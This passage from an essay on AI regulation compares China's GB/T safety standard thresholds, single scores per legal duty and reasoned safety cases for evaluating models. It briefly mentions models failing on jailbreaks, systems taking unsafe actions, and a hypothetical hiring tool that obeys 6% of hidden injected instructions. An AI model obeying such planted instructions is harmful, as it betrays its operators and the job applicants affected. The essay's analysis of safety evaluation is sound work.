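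A company can tell from these rules whether it has passed, which it often can't under EU law. But if a tester samples 1,000 outputs and finds 905 acceptable, the service passes with 90.5% even though the 95% confidence interval runs from 88.7% to 92.3%, so the true rate could be below 90%. If the questions were spread evenly over the 31 types of risk, a service could also fail every question on three of them and still meet the 90% rule. The result also depends on how hard the questions are, since the same model might score 99% on ordinary requests and 60% on jailbreaks.

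The standard mainly covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the system under which providers register them with the authorities. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, but Tech Jack Solutions explains that such standards become obligatory in practice when regulators refer to them. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek are among the organisations that helped draft the standard. CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

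### One score per duty, or a reasoned case?

A single score for each legal duty is quick to read and applies the same standard to every provider. A regulator with few staff could compare dozens of models, and a provider that missed a published limit would find it hard to explain the result away. Scores also make it easy to see whether a new version of a model is worse than the last one.

Providers will work on whatever a benchmark measures, and a grade cut-off can turn a trivial difference into a different verdict. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* grades models on four equally weighted dimensions, drawn partly from the AI Act's requirements. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale gets a B with 65 points, and with 64 it would have got a C. Averaging can also let excellent results in one area offset dangerous ones in another.

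Raza and colleagues try to keep the convenience of scores while avoiding this problem. They report eight separate dimensions and calculate a total only when a particular decision needs one, using weights that the evaluator must declare and justify beforehand. Every score has a confidence interval, and a dimension without a suitable test is marked as not applicable instead of getting a zero. Some failures override all other results. For example, a system that takes unsafe actions at least 20% of the time gets the lowest band for safety. This is a clear improvement on a plain average, but the 20% threshold is still a choice, and the rule doesn't apply to a system at 19%.

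A reasoned case, like the safety case for a hypothetical assistant, suits legal terms such as "appropriate", whose meaning depends on how people use a product. The shop could argue that 6% is low enough because a person reads every recommended application, and support this with records of how often that person catches a bad recommendation. The shop could also explain conflicting results instead of averaging them. Prandi and colleagues likewise recommend that regulators ask for a "portfolio of evidence" that includes red-teaming and monitoring during use as well as benchmarks.

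But the provider usually writes the case and chooses what goes into it. Readers can miss a bad result buried in a long document, two experts may judge the same argument differently, and checking a case takes far more time than reading a score. The Code relies mostly on this kind of reasoning, so it needs enough qualified people at the AI Office and among outside evaluators.

A fixed test with a published limit is good at catching clear failures, while a reasoned case is better for deciding whether a product that passes is safe enough for its use. If the shop's tool had obeyed 60% of the hidden instructions, a regulator would need little further evidence that it fails. At 6%, the shop still has to explain why that rate is low enough for a tool that helps decide who gets a job.
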